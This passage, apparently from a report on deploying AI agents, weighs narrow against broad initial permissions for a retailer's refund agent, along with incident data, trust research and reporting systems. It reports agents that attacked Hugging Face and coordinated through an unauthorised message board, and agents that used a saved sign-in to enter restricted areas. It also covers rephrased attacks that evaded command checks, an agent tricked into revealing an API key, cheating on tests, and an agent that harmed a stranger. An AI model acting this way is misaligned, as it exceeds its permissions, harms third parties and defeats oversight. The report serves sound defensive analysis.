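1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

A flawed agent that starts with broad permissions has a 97% chance of causing at least one such disaster within a year. If the retailer runs the ten-day trial first, the chance is still 88%. By the 3/n rule, a trial would need 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of exposing the flaw, which would take 300 days and cost $150,000. Tightening permissions afterwards doesn't help much either, because the first error is already a disaster.

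A failure can be rare overall but common in particular circumstances. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline. They made one version of each with the hazard blamed in the report and a control version without it. In the Replit case, the hazard was that software tests used the live database, so running them wiped live data. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% without it. The higher figures aren't failure rates for ordinary work, because they come from tasks built to include a known hazard.

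The retailer can use the same idea to shorten its trial. Suppose one request in 25,000 contains a hazard and the agent falls for it a quarter of the time, which again gives p = 0.00001. The retailer can plant the hazard in sandbox requests instead of waiting for it to turn up. Eleven independent tries would give a 96% chance of exposing the flaw. Such tests can be cheap. Wang and colleagues put the cost of running their whole collection on a new model at between $0.54 and $47.

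This works only for hazards that somebody has thought of. For the rest, the retailer needs a standing limit, which restricts the action itself however good the agent's record is. Saar (2026), in *AI Agent Security*, similarly recommends basing limits on the damage an agent could cause. The host could refuse any call that changes more than one customer's record and withhold the tool for deleting records. The agent might be just as likely to try something disastrous, but it couldn't complete it.

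*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) covers one developer's rules for coding agents, including a program that blocked dangerous commands. In logs from 74 sessions, the program stopped 13 of 19 commands to delete a folder and its contents, and all four attempts to overwrite the history of a shared code repository. These counts don't show how many of the blocked commands would have done damage, or whether the six deletions that went through were harmless. In the replications, checks that matched the text of an action were fairly weak, because some rephrased attacks got past them. Taking away the tool or the password is therefore safer than checking for forbidden wording.

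A person must also handle whatever a standing limit blocks. This adds little work where irreversible actions are as rare as they were in Anthropic's sample (0.8%), but a retailer can't ban its refund agent from paying refunds, since that is the agent's job.

### Changing the assumptions

The break-even loss of $2,500 depends on four assumptions that are often false:

- Clerks catch every harmful action.
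- The retailer runs a single agent.
- Nobody is trying to make the agent fail.
- The retailer bears the whole loss.

**Reviewers miss errors.** Suppose clerks catch 40% of harmful actions, and an accountant finds the flaw on the tenth day under either approach. A single catch reveals the flaw, so on average about 1.5 harmful actions get past the clerks, compared with ten under a broad start. The break-even loss rises only slightly, to about $2,900. If the clerks are as tired as Anthropic's testers were late in a session and catch 5%, about 7.5 harmful actions get through, and the break-even loss is about $9,900. A narrow start can therefore work with fairly careless reviewers when the same error recurs, provided someone investigates the first one they catch. If a single action would be disastrous, there may be no second chance to catch it, and a 40% catch rate leaves a 60% chance that it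 goes ahead.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he described companies relying on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, though the monitors may share the weaknesses of the agents they watch.

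**Copies of an agent can fail together.** Suppose a retail chain runs 50 copies of the agent, each handling 1,000 requests a day. If flaws appeared independently, about ten copies would have one, and together they would cause roughly 100 harmful actions in ten days. But copies of the same model with the same instructions probably share their flaws. If they do, the chain has an 80% chance of no harm and a 20% chance of about 500 harmful actions. The average is still 100, so the expected loss is the same, but 500 harmful actions at $2,500 each would cost $1.25 million. A chain that couldn't survive that loss should be more cautious than the formula implies.

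Shared flaws also make a narrow start more worthwhile, because a trial of one copy reveals the flaw in all of them. If the chain tries one copy first instead of starting all 50 at once, the same $5,000 protects it against 50 times the loss, and the break-even loss falls to $50, not counting the cost of delaying the other 49 copies.

Agents can also influence each other. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that the group they belonged to exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board.

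Using an agent from another vendor as a reviewer may not help. In one replication, an agent looking for health statistics on a government website found that the browser had a saved sign-in for a restricted area. The five models tested, from four companies, entered it in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 control runs. A reviewer built on a competitor's model could easily approve the same step.

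**Attackers' failure rate changes over time.** A fraudster who finds wording that works will use it again, and may wait until the clerks have stopped checking. With 20 refunds a day at $50 each, he would take $10,000 in ten days. A limit of $100 per bank account would force him to open 100 accounts to take that much.

METR had such a loss in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes how an attacker got an agent to reveal a key to a paid AI service, and then used the key for three weeks. METR had received the credits free of charge, so the $600,000 is their commercial value, about $29,000 a day. The theft was hard to notice because METR's researchers also used the service heavily. METR had no way to cap spending on such keys, but a cap somewhat above normal use could have limited the loss from the first day, even before anyone noticed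 the theft. According to METR (2026), the attacker got in because a fault had silently switched off the login check. A fail-safe default would have denied access when the check stopped working.

Attackers don't seem to cause most of the harm that people report. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues collected, 62 involved no attacker. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of 547 confirmed safety failures in coding agents, likewise found that the most serious ones arose during ordinary tasks. But both collections include only problems that someone noticed and reported, so they may miss successful attacks, which attackers have no reason to report.

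**Other people bear some of the loss.** Suppose the agent sends one customer's address and order history to a stranger. Each such error costs $10,000 in total, but the retailer bears only $2,000 of it. The retailer's own expected loss under a broad start is $4,000, less than the $5,000 trial, so it chooses the broad start even though the expected loss to everyone is $20,000.

An agent can harm someone who has had no dealings with it. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an Australian gym member whose personal agent, apparently without the member's knowledge, removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class. The member got a place. The agent apologised but couldn't restore the other person's position.

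Liability could correct the retailer's calculation. At the hearing where Painter spoke, Senator Josh Hawley argued that companies should pay for the damage their AI systems cause. Krishnan reports that Hawley meant companies that deploy agents as well as those that build them. If only the developer had to pay, the retailer would have no more reason than before to run a trial. Hawley's view conflicts with that of the White House and much of his own party, and the hearing ended without agreement.

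Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a group has sued over the Hugging Face attack. The group wants a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, which is closer to a standing limit, and isn't seeking damages. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

### When is it worth waiting?

The break-even calculation treats an irreversible loss like any other. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason to treat it differently in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop natural land when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if preserved. Because development can't be undone, people who develop the land now lose the chance to act on what they learn later, whereas people who wait can still choose to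 develop it. The value of keeping that chance is called option value, and it exists even for someone who cares only about the average result.

Suppose the retailer wants its agent to delete old order records, which would save $30,000. There is a 20% chance that the agent can't recognise the records needed for warranty claims, and losing those would cost $100,000. If the retailer gives permission today, the expected gain is:

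$30,000 − 0.2 × $100,000 = $10,000

This looks worthwhile. But the retailer could instead wait a month, which reduces the saving to $28,000, while the agent only lists the records it would delete. If clerks check the list and learn for certain whether the agent has the flaw, the retailer gives permission only if it doesn't. The expected gain is then:

0.8 × $28,000 = $22,400

Waiting is therefore worth $12,400 more than deciding at once. But if nobody checks the list, the retailer learns nothing from the month's wait. Deleting the records then has an expected gain of $28,000 − $20,000 = $8,000, and the wait has cost $2,000.

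Most tests fall between these extremes. If the check had a 9.5% chance of exposing the flaw, as in the ten-day trial for rare failures, waiting would be worth about $9,400, slightly less than giving permission at once. Waiting is worth more only if that chance is above about 14%. A manager who wants to wait because an action is irreversible should therefore be able to say what the company will learn in the meantime.

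The retailer could also keep a backup. Restoring a few records would then cost much less than $100,000, so the retailer would have little reason to wait.

### Why incident counts give no rate

To use real figures in the calculation, the retailer would need to know the rate of harm per action. Public databases count incidents, but not the actions that went well. If agents caused 44 incidents, the rate would be about one in 23,000 if they had taken a million actions, and one in 227 million if they had taken ten billion. Few companies would bother with a trial at the lower rate.

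METR's database had 44 incidents by May 2026, according to Mint. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* defines them as cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and gives their origins:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of models' abilities. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in these tests and included only the ones it thought most interesting.
- 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on three of its models.
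- Two came anonymously from companies that took part in METR's assessment of risks from agents used inside AI laboratories.

The large number from Anthropic may only mean that Anthropic publishes more than other companies. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies never noticed or reported. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that companies participating in the assessment could redact information or withdraw without anyone announcing it.

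The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published after the July attack, still gave the count as 44. Agents had obviously kept causing incidents since May, but a collection like this grows only when somebody adds to it, so an unchanged count is no evidence that agents became safer.

Other counts are far larger. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the British government, had recorded over 1,600 incidents in 2026, including more than 300 in July, almost twice as many as in June. Its figures come from people's posts on the social network X. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) propose this method in *Scheming in the wild* because laboratory tests may show behaviour that never occurs in real use. The count may have risen in July because people were using agents more, or because the Hugging Face attack that month made them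 readier to post about agents.

Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing 'tens of thousands' of security incidents* repeats an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating that many incidents. Some were deliberate internal tests. The difference between 44 and tens of thousands comes largely from what people choose to count and disclose. None of these databases sorts agents by whether they started with narrow or broad permissions, so even a reliable incident rate wouldn't show which approach led to more harm.

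OpenAI has published something closer to a rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal runs by coding agents over five months. About 1,000 runs set off alerts of moderate severity, and no real run reached the highest level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most about one run in 20,000 set off a moderate alert. But many of those alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the system, an alert doesn't necessarily mean harm occurred, and the count leaves out anything the monitor missed. A run also contains many actions, so the figure can't simply replace p.

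The best data on the harm done by agent failures come from ordinary programming. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118, or about four for every five sessions. In 90.5% of them, the agent wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage to a system. Most of these errors would therefore be well below the break-even loss, which supports starting with broad permissions for much everyday programming.

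The remaining 9.5% would be about one case per 13 sessions. That figure is rough because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. The overall rate of such episodes fell over time, but a growing share involved agents breaking an explicit instruction, which is a reason to enforce limits outside the agent. The study includes only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned in the chat, so a coding agent's equivalent of the double payments would be missing.

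## How does each approach affect trust inside an organisation?

A developer who trusts a coding agent too much won't look for its errors, and a developer who fears losing it may not mention them. Trust therefore affects how much an organisation learns about its agents as well as how it uses them.

Trust is well placed when people rely on an agent about as much as its actual reliability justifies, so more trust isn't always better. If the refund agent gets nearly all small refunds right, a clerk who redoes each one is wasting time. A clerk who approves a $900 refund unread because the small ones were fine trusts it too much. Three relationships matter here:

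- **Staff and the agent:** whether clerks use its recommendations, and how closely they check them.
- **Managers and the team that runs the agent:** whether managers believe the team's figures and expect to hear about errors.
- **Staff and the rules:** whether staff expect permissions to follow the evidence, and expect fair treatment if they report a problem.

After the double payments, the clerks might still like the agent, but finance might no longer believe anything customer service says about it. Cruise lost its permits partly because of how its car drove and partly because the regulator thought the company had concealed information.

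### What people do after seeing an algorithm fail

The best-known experiments, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), are older than today's agents. The five studies had 2,367 participants. In three studies, participants predicted business students' success from their applications, and in two they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks. In four of the studies, participants were randomly assigned to first see the results of the model, of a person (usually themselves), of both or of neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's next predictions would determine their bonus.

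People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline passenger task. But participants who had watched the model work were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 610 (83%) saw the model do better, and as a group they still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Watching a person make larger mistakes had no significant effect on how often participants chose the person.

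Disappointment may explain part of this. In one of the airline studies, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. The retailer could tell its staff before the launch how many wrong refunds a day to expect, although Dietvorst and colleagues didn't test whether such a warning helps.

The choice in these studies was also all or nothing, which is unusual at work. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) describe the wider evidence on mistrust of algorithms as mixed, and their paper is titled *Algorithm appreciation: People prefer algorithmic to human judgment*. The findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose confidence after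 seeing errors.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a gentler decline with a generative AI tool that draws diagrams. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five, then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Break-even bid at the same success rate |
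|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column multiplies the reward by the success rate that participants had seen. By that standard they undervalued the tool at every level, and most of all when it had failed only once. But their bids fell by only six cents while its value fell by 20, so they didn't abandon it. They may have bid low because they had to write the instructions themselves and expected to do worse than the demonstration. Everyone saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't show how much damage the first failure does.

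When an agent starts with broad permissions, the first failure people notice is likely to be a real one. The retailer's managers hear for almost three weeks that all is well, then learn of about 100 double payments in one morning. The double payments are only 0.5% of the refunds, and a single extra check would prevent most of them. If the managers react like Dietvorst's participants, they may still take the agent off refunds altogether.

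With a narrow start, clerks who review 1,000 recommendations a day see far more of the agent's mistakes than they would if it worked alone, which could put them off it too. But they can correct each mistake before it does harm, and the 2016 follow-up suggests that this makes people more tolerant. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared the two ways of starting an agent.

### Trust that outgrows the evidence

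People tend to pay less attention to an agent while it performs well. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) calls this complacency and finds that it occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. A clerk who answers the phone between approvals is in a similar position, and a reminder to be careful probably won't help for long.

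Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues observed something similar with a coding agent. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), they had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that an automatic check caught in two, and had a defect that the check missed in the other two. They told participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

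Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did more than run the automatic check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. There were only 35 tasks in which their targeted checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking the clerks whether they are confident in the refund agent.

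The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that an incident teaches people to be careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, people did about equally well before and after a visible failure. An organisation that starts with broad permissions shouldn't count on its staff staying alert after an incident, so it needs a limit that the software enforces.

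When an agent starts with narrow permissions, an organisation can mistake its reviewers' complacency for improvement in the agent. Suppose the refund agent gets 50 of its 1,000 daily recommendations wrong every day for a month, but the share of those errors that the clerks catch falls from 40% in the first week to 10% in the fourth. Corrections drop from 20 a day to five, and the clerks say the agent has become very good. The retailer then widens the agent's permissions, unless it has tested the clerks with planted errors and found that they are missing more of them.

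Experienced staff may not be much safer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with AI agents made no difference to how many defects people fixed, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

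Two remedies look promising. One is to hand control back to people from time to time, which *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes as well established. The retailer could hide the agent's recommendations one morning a week and let the clerks decide those requests alone. It could then also compare their independent decisions with the agent's recommendations. The other remedy is to show people what they missed. After participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of that improvement.

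### Does an apology help?

Weber and Taneja cite a 2018 article in which de Visser, Pak and Shaw argue that repairing trust becomes important as machines move from automation to autonomy. Most experiments on trust repair since then have used robots or chatbots, so they are only a rough guide to an agent in an office.

Words alone have a limited effect on restoring trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations, and an experiment in which none of them fully restored trust. The robot in that experiment kept making errors, so trust may not have had time to recover. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and trust falls especially sharply when a robot breaks a promise. The retailer should therefore test its fix before promising customers that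 double payments won't happen again.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a robot before and after it failed and apologised. The apology restored their ratings of the robot's communication well, its competence partly and its decision-making only modestly. Permissions depend mainly on trust in an agent's decision-making, so an apology may make people like an agent again without restoring much of their confidence in its judgment.

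Proof of improvement seems to work better. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites a study in which trust rose above its initial level after the system showed that it had improved. For severe failures, *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026) recommends compensation and commitments with clear timelines, and it says trust can't be repaired without a clear account of who was responsible. The retailer could refund bank charges to the customers it has to chase, name the faulty matching rule, and let the clerks watch the agent handle the known duplicates correctly.

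None of these works measured whether restricting an agent restores reliance on it. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions* only proposes switching automatically to verification or human confirmation after errors. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) provides some evidence from interviews with users of personal AI companions. One user made her agent read-only after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. Another described running out of patience after repeated failures. Restricting an agent may therefore be an alternative to giving up on it, though a few interviews can't show how often people choose to do so.

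Restored trust is good only if the agent deserves it. If an apology restored the clerks' trust while the matching rule stayed broken, the next double payment would be harder to catch. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment in which blaming external factors was the most effective explanation, but the retailer shouldn't blame its vendor for a rule its own staff wrote.

### Reporting an error without losing the agent

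Tightening permissions after incidents can discourage people from reporting them, and managers can't fix problems they don't know about. Suppose a clerk on the team that runs the refund agent notices a double payment. If the team reports it, the agent stops for five days, and the team has to pay ten clerks $200 a day each, or $10,000 in total. If the team stays silent, there is a 20% chance that finance will find the error and impose the same restriction, so silence costs the team $2,000 on average, compared with $10,000 for reporting.

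Harsher punishment for concealment could change this, but the penalty on discovery would have to be at least $50,000, or $1 million for a near miss that finance has a 1% chance of finding. Making a report cheaper is more practical. The retailer could pay the replacement clerks from a central budget and restrict only second refunds.

Aviation had this problem with near misses. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction on the way to Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

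The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began work in April 1976. The FAA pays for it but asked NASA to run it, because it recognised that people wouldn't trust a programme run by the agency that enforces the rules, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The system protects people who report in several ways:

- **Identity:** analysts remove everything that could identify the reporter and destroy the original report, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In 2012 its director said that it had never broken confidentiality in a million reports (Wood (2012), in *ASRS marks 1 million reports*).
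- **Evidence:** the FAA may not use a report to take action against anyone, except in the case of accidents and crimes (NASA (2021)).
- **Penalties:** the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years, and the event must not involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence.
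- **Independence:** the system's analysts and managers may not work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

Reports grew from about 400 a month at first to 8,841 a month in 2023. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA considers the increase a good sign. More incidents could also explain part of the increase, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The figures are good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under these conditions, but they don't measure how much safer the system made flying.

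An equivalent for AI agents would have to protect the person who reports a problem, but not the agent's permission. ASRS passes on hazards to organisations that can correct them, while the pilot who reported one keeps their licence. A clerk who reports a double payment shouldn't lose a bonus, but the agent may have to lose its permission to pay second refunds. If the retailer promised to leave the permission alone, it would encourage honest reporting but leave customers exposed to further errors.

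The reports should go to somebody who is outside the team that runs the agent and doesn't decide its permissions, such as an internal auditor. Confidentiality will be weaker than in aviation, because everyone at the retailer knows who runs the refund agent, so the retailer will have to rely mainly on its promise not to punish people. Ten days is also too long a deadline for an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day, so the retailer might require a report by the next morning.

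A reporting system confined to one company would repeat the failure that preceded the TWA crash, because another retailer using the same vendor would never hear of the fault. Judging by the two anonymous cases in METR's database, companies still share little information of this kind. An independent body could collect near-miss reports from many companies, remove the names and warn the vendors. The protected channel should exclude cases of serious harm, as aviation's excludes accidents, so that a company can't use a confidential report to avoid an investigation.

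### Who signs the promotion?

In Weber and Taneja's design, a person must authorise every promotion, while demotion is automatic. This is sensible for safety, but blame falls just as unevenly as it does for lifting a restriction, because the record names only the manager who approved. A manager concerned mainly with their own career will therefore ask for more evidence than the risk justifies.

When an agent starts with broad permissions, nobody may have signed off on them, and after an incident people argue about who was responsible. When Amazon attributed the interruption involving Kiro to user error, the blame fell on whoever had set up the access rather than on anyone who had decided how much access an agent should have. The retailer can avoid this by recording who chose the initial permissions and why, even if nobody wants to run a trial.

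A signature also provides little assurance if the signer doesn't understand what they are signing. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* knew what the code should produce but didn't fully understand how it worked, and accepted it after running the test cases. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that people in this position can remain formally responsible without understanding enough to exercise that responsibility. The retailer should choose a signer who knows how refunds go wrong, even if someone more senior is available.

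Deadlines make things worse. In the interviews that preceded the experiment, one person admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. A deadline can also tempt a team to repeat a failed test until the agent passes by luck, then get the manager to sign by presenting the successful attempt. If the agent has a 5% chance of passing a three-day test it should fail, ten attempts in the month before a launch raise the chance of at least one pass to about 40%.

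Whoever signs off on broader permissions for an agent should see every attempt, including the failed ones. The head of customer service, who promised shorter queues, can ask for the promotion, but somebody in finance should sign it. Anyone who refuses a promotion should also have to give their name and a reason. If the agent later fails, the retailer should judge the signer on whether the evidence met the agreed standard at the time, because managers who are blamed for every promotion that turns out badly will soon stop signing.

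### When tightening reassures people

Restricting an agent after an incident may reduce trust, because everybody learns that something went wrong. One unnamed source described a chilling effect at banks that tightened their controls. But staff may also see a restriction as a sign that somebody is in charge, particularly if they had noticed errors and wondered whether anyone cared.

This has some indirect support. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* cites a study in which people considered agents that corrected their own errors more capable than agents that made none. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) hypothesises that when an AI system instead corrects a human adviser, people lose less trust if they see the correction, because it shows that the process has safeguards. Neither paper covers a company cutting an agent's permissions, so the argument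 is plausible but untested.

Trust probably depends a lot on what the retailer tells its staff. If the agent disappears from the clerks' screens one morning without explanation, they will assume the worst about it, and perhaps about their jobs. A short notice could explain that the agent paid some customers twice, that a clerk will handle second refunds for the next 30 days, that the agent's other work continues, and which test will determine whether the restriction ends. It should also thank the accountant who found the error, if the accountant doesn't mind being named.
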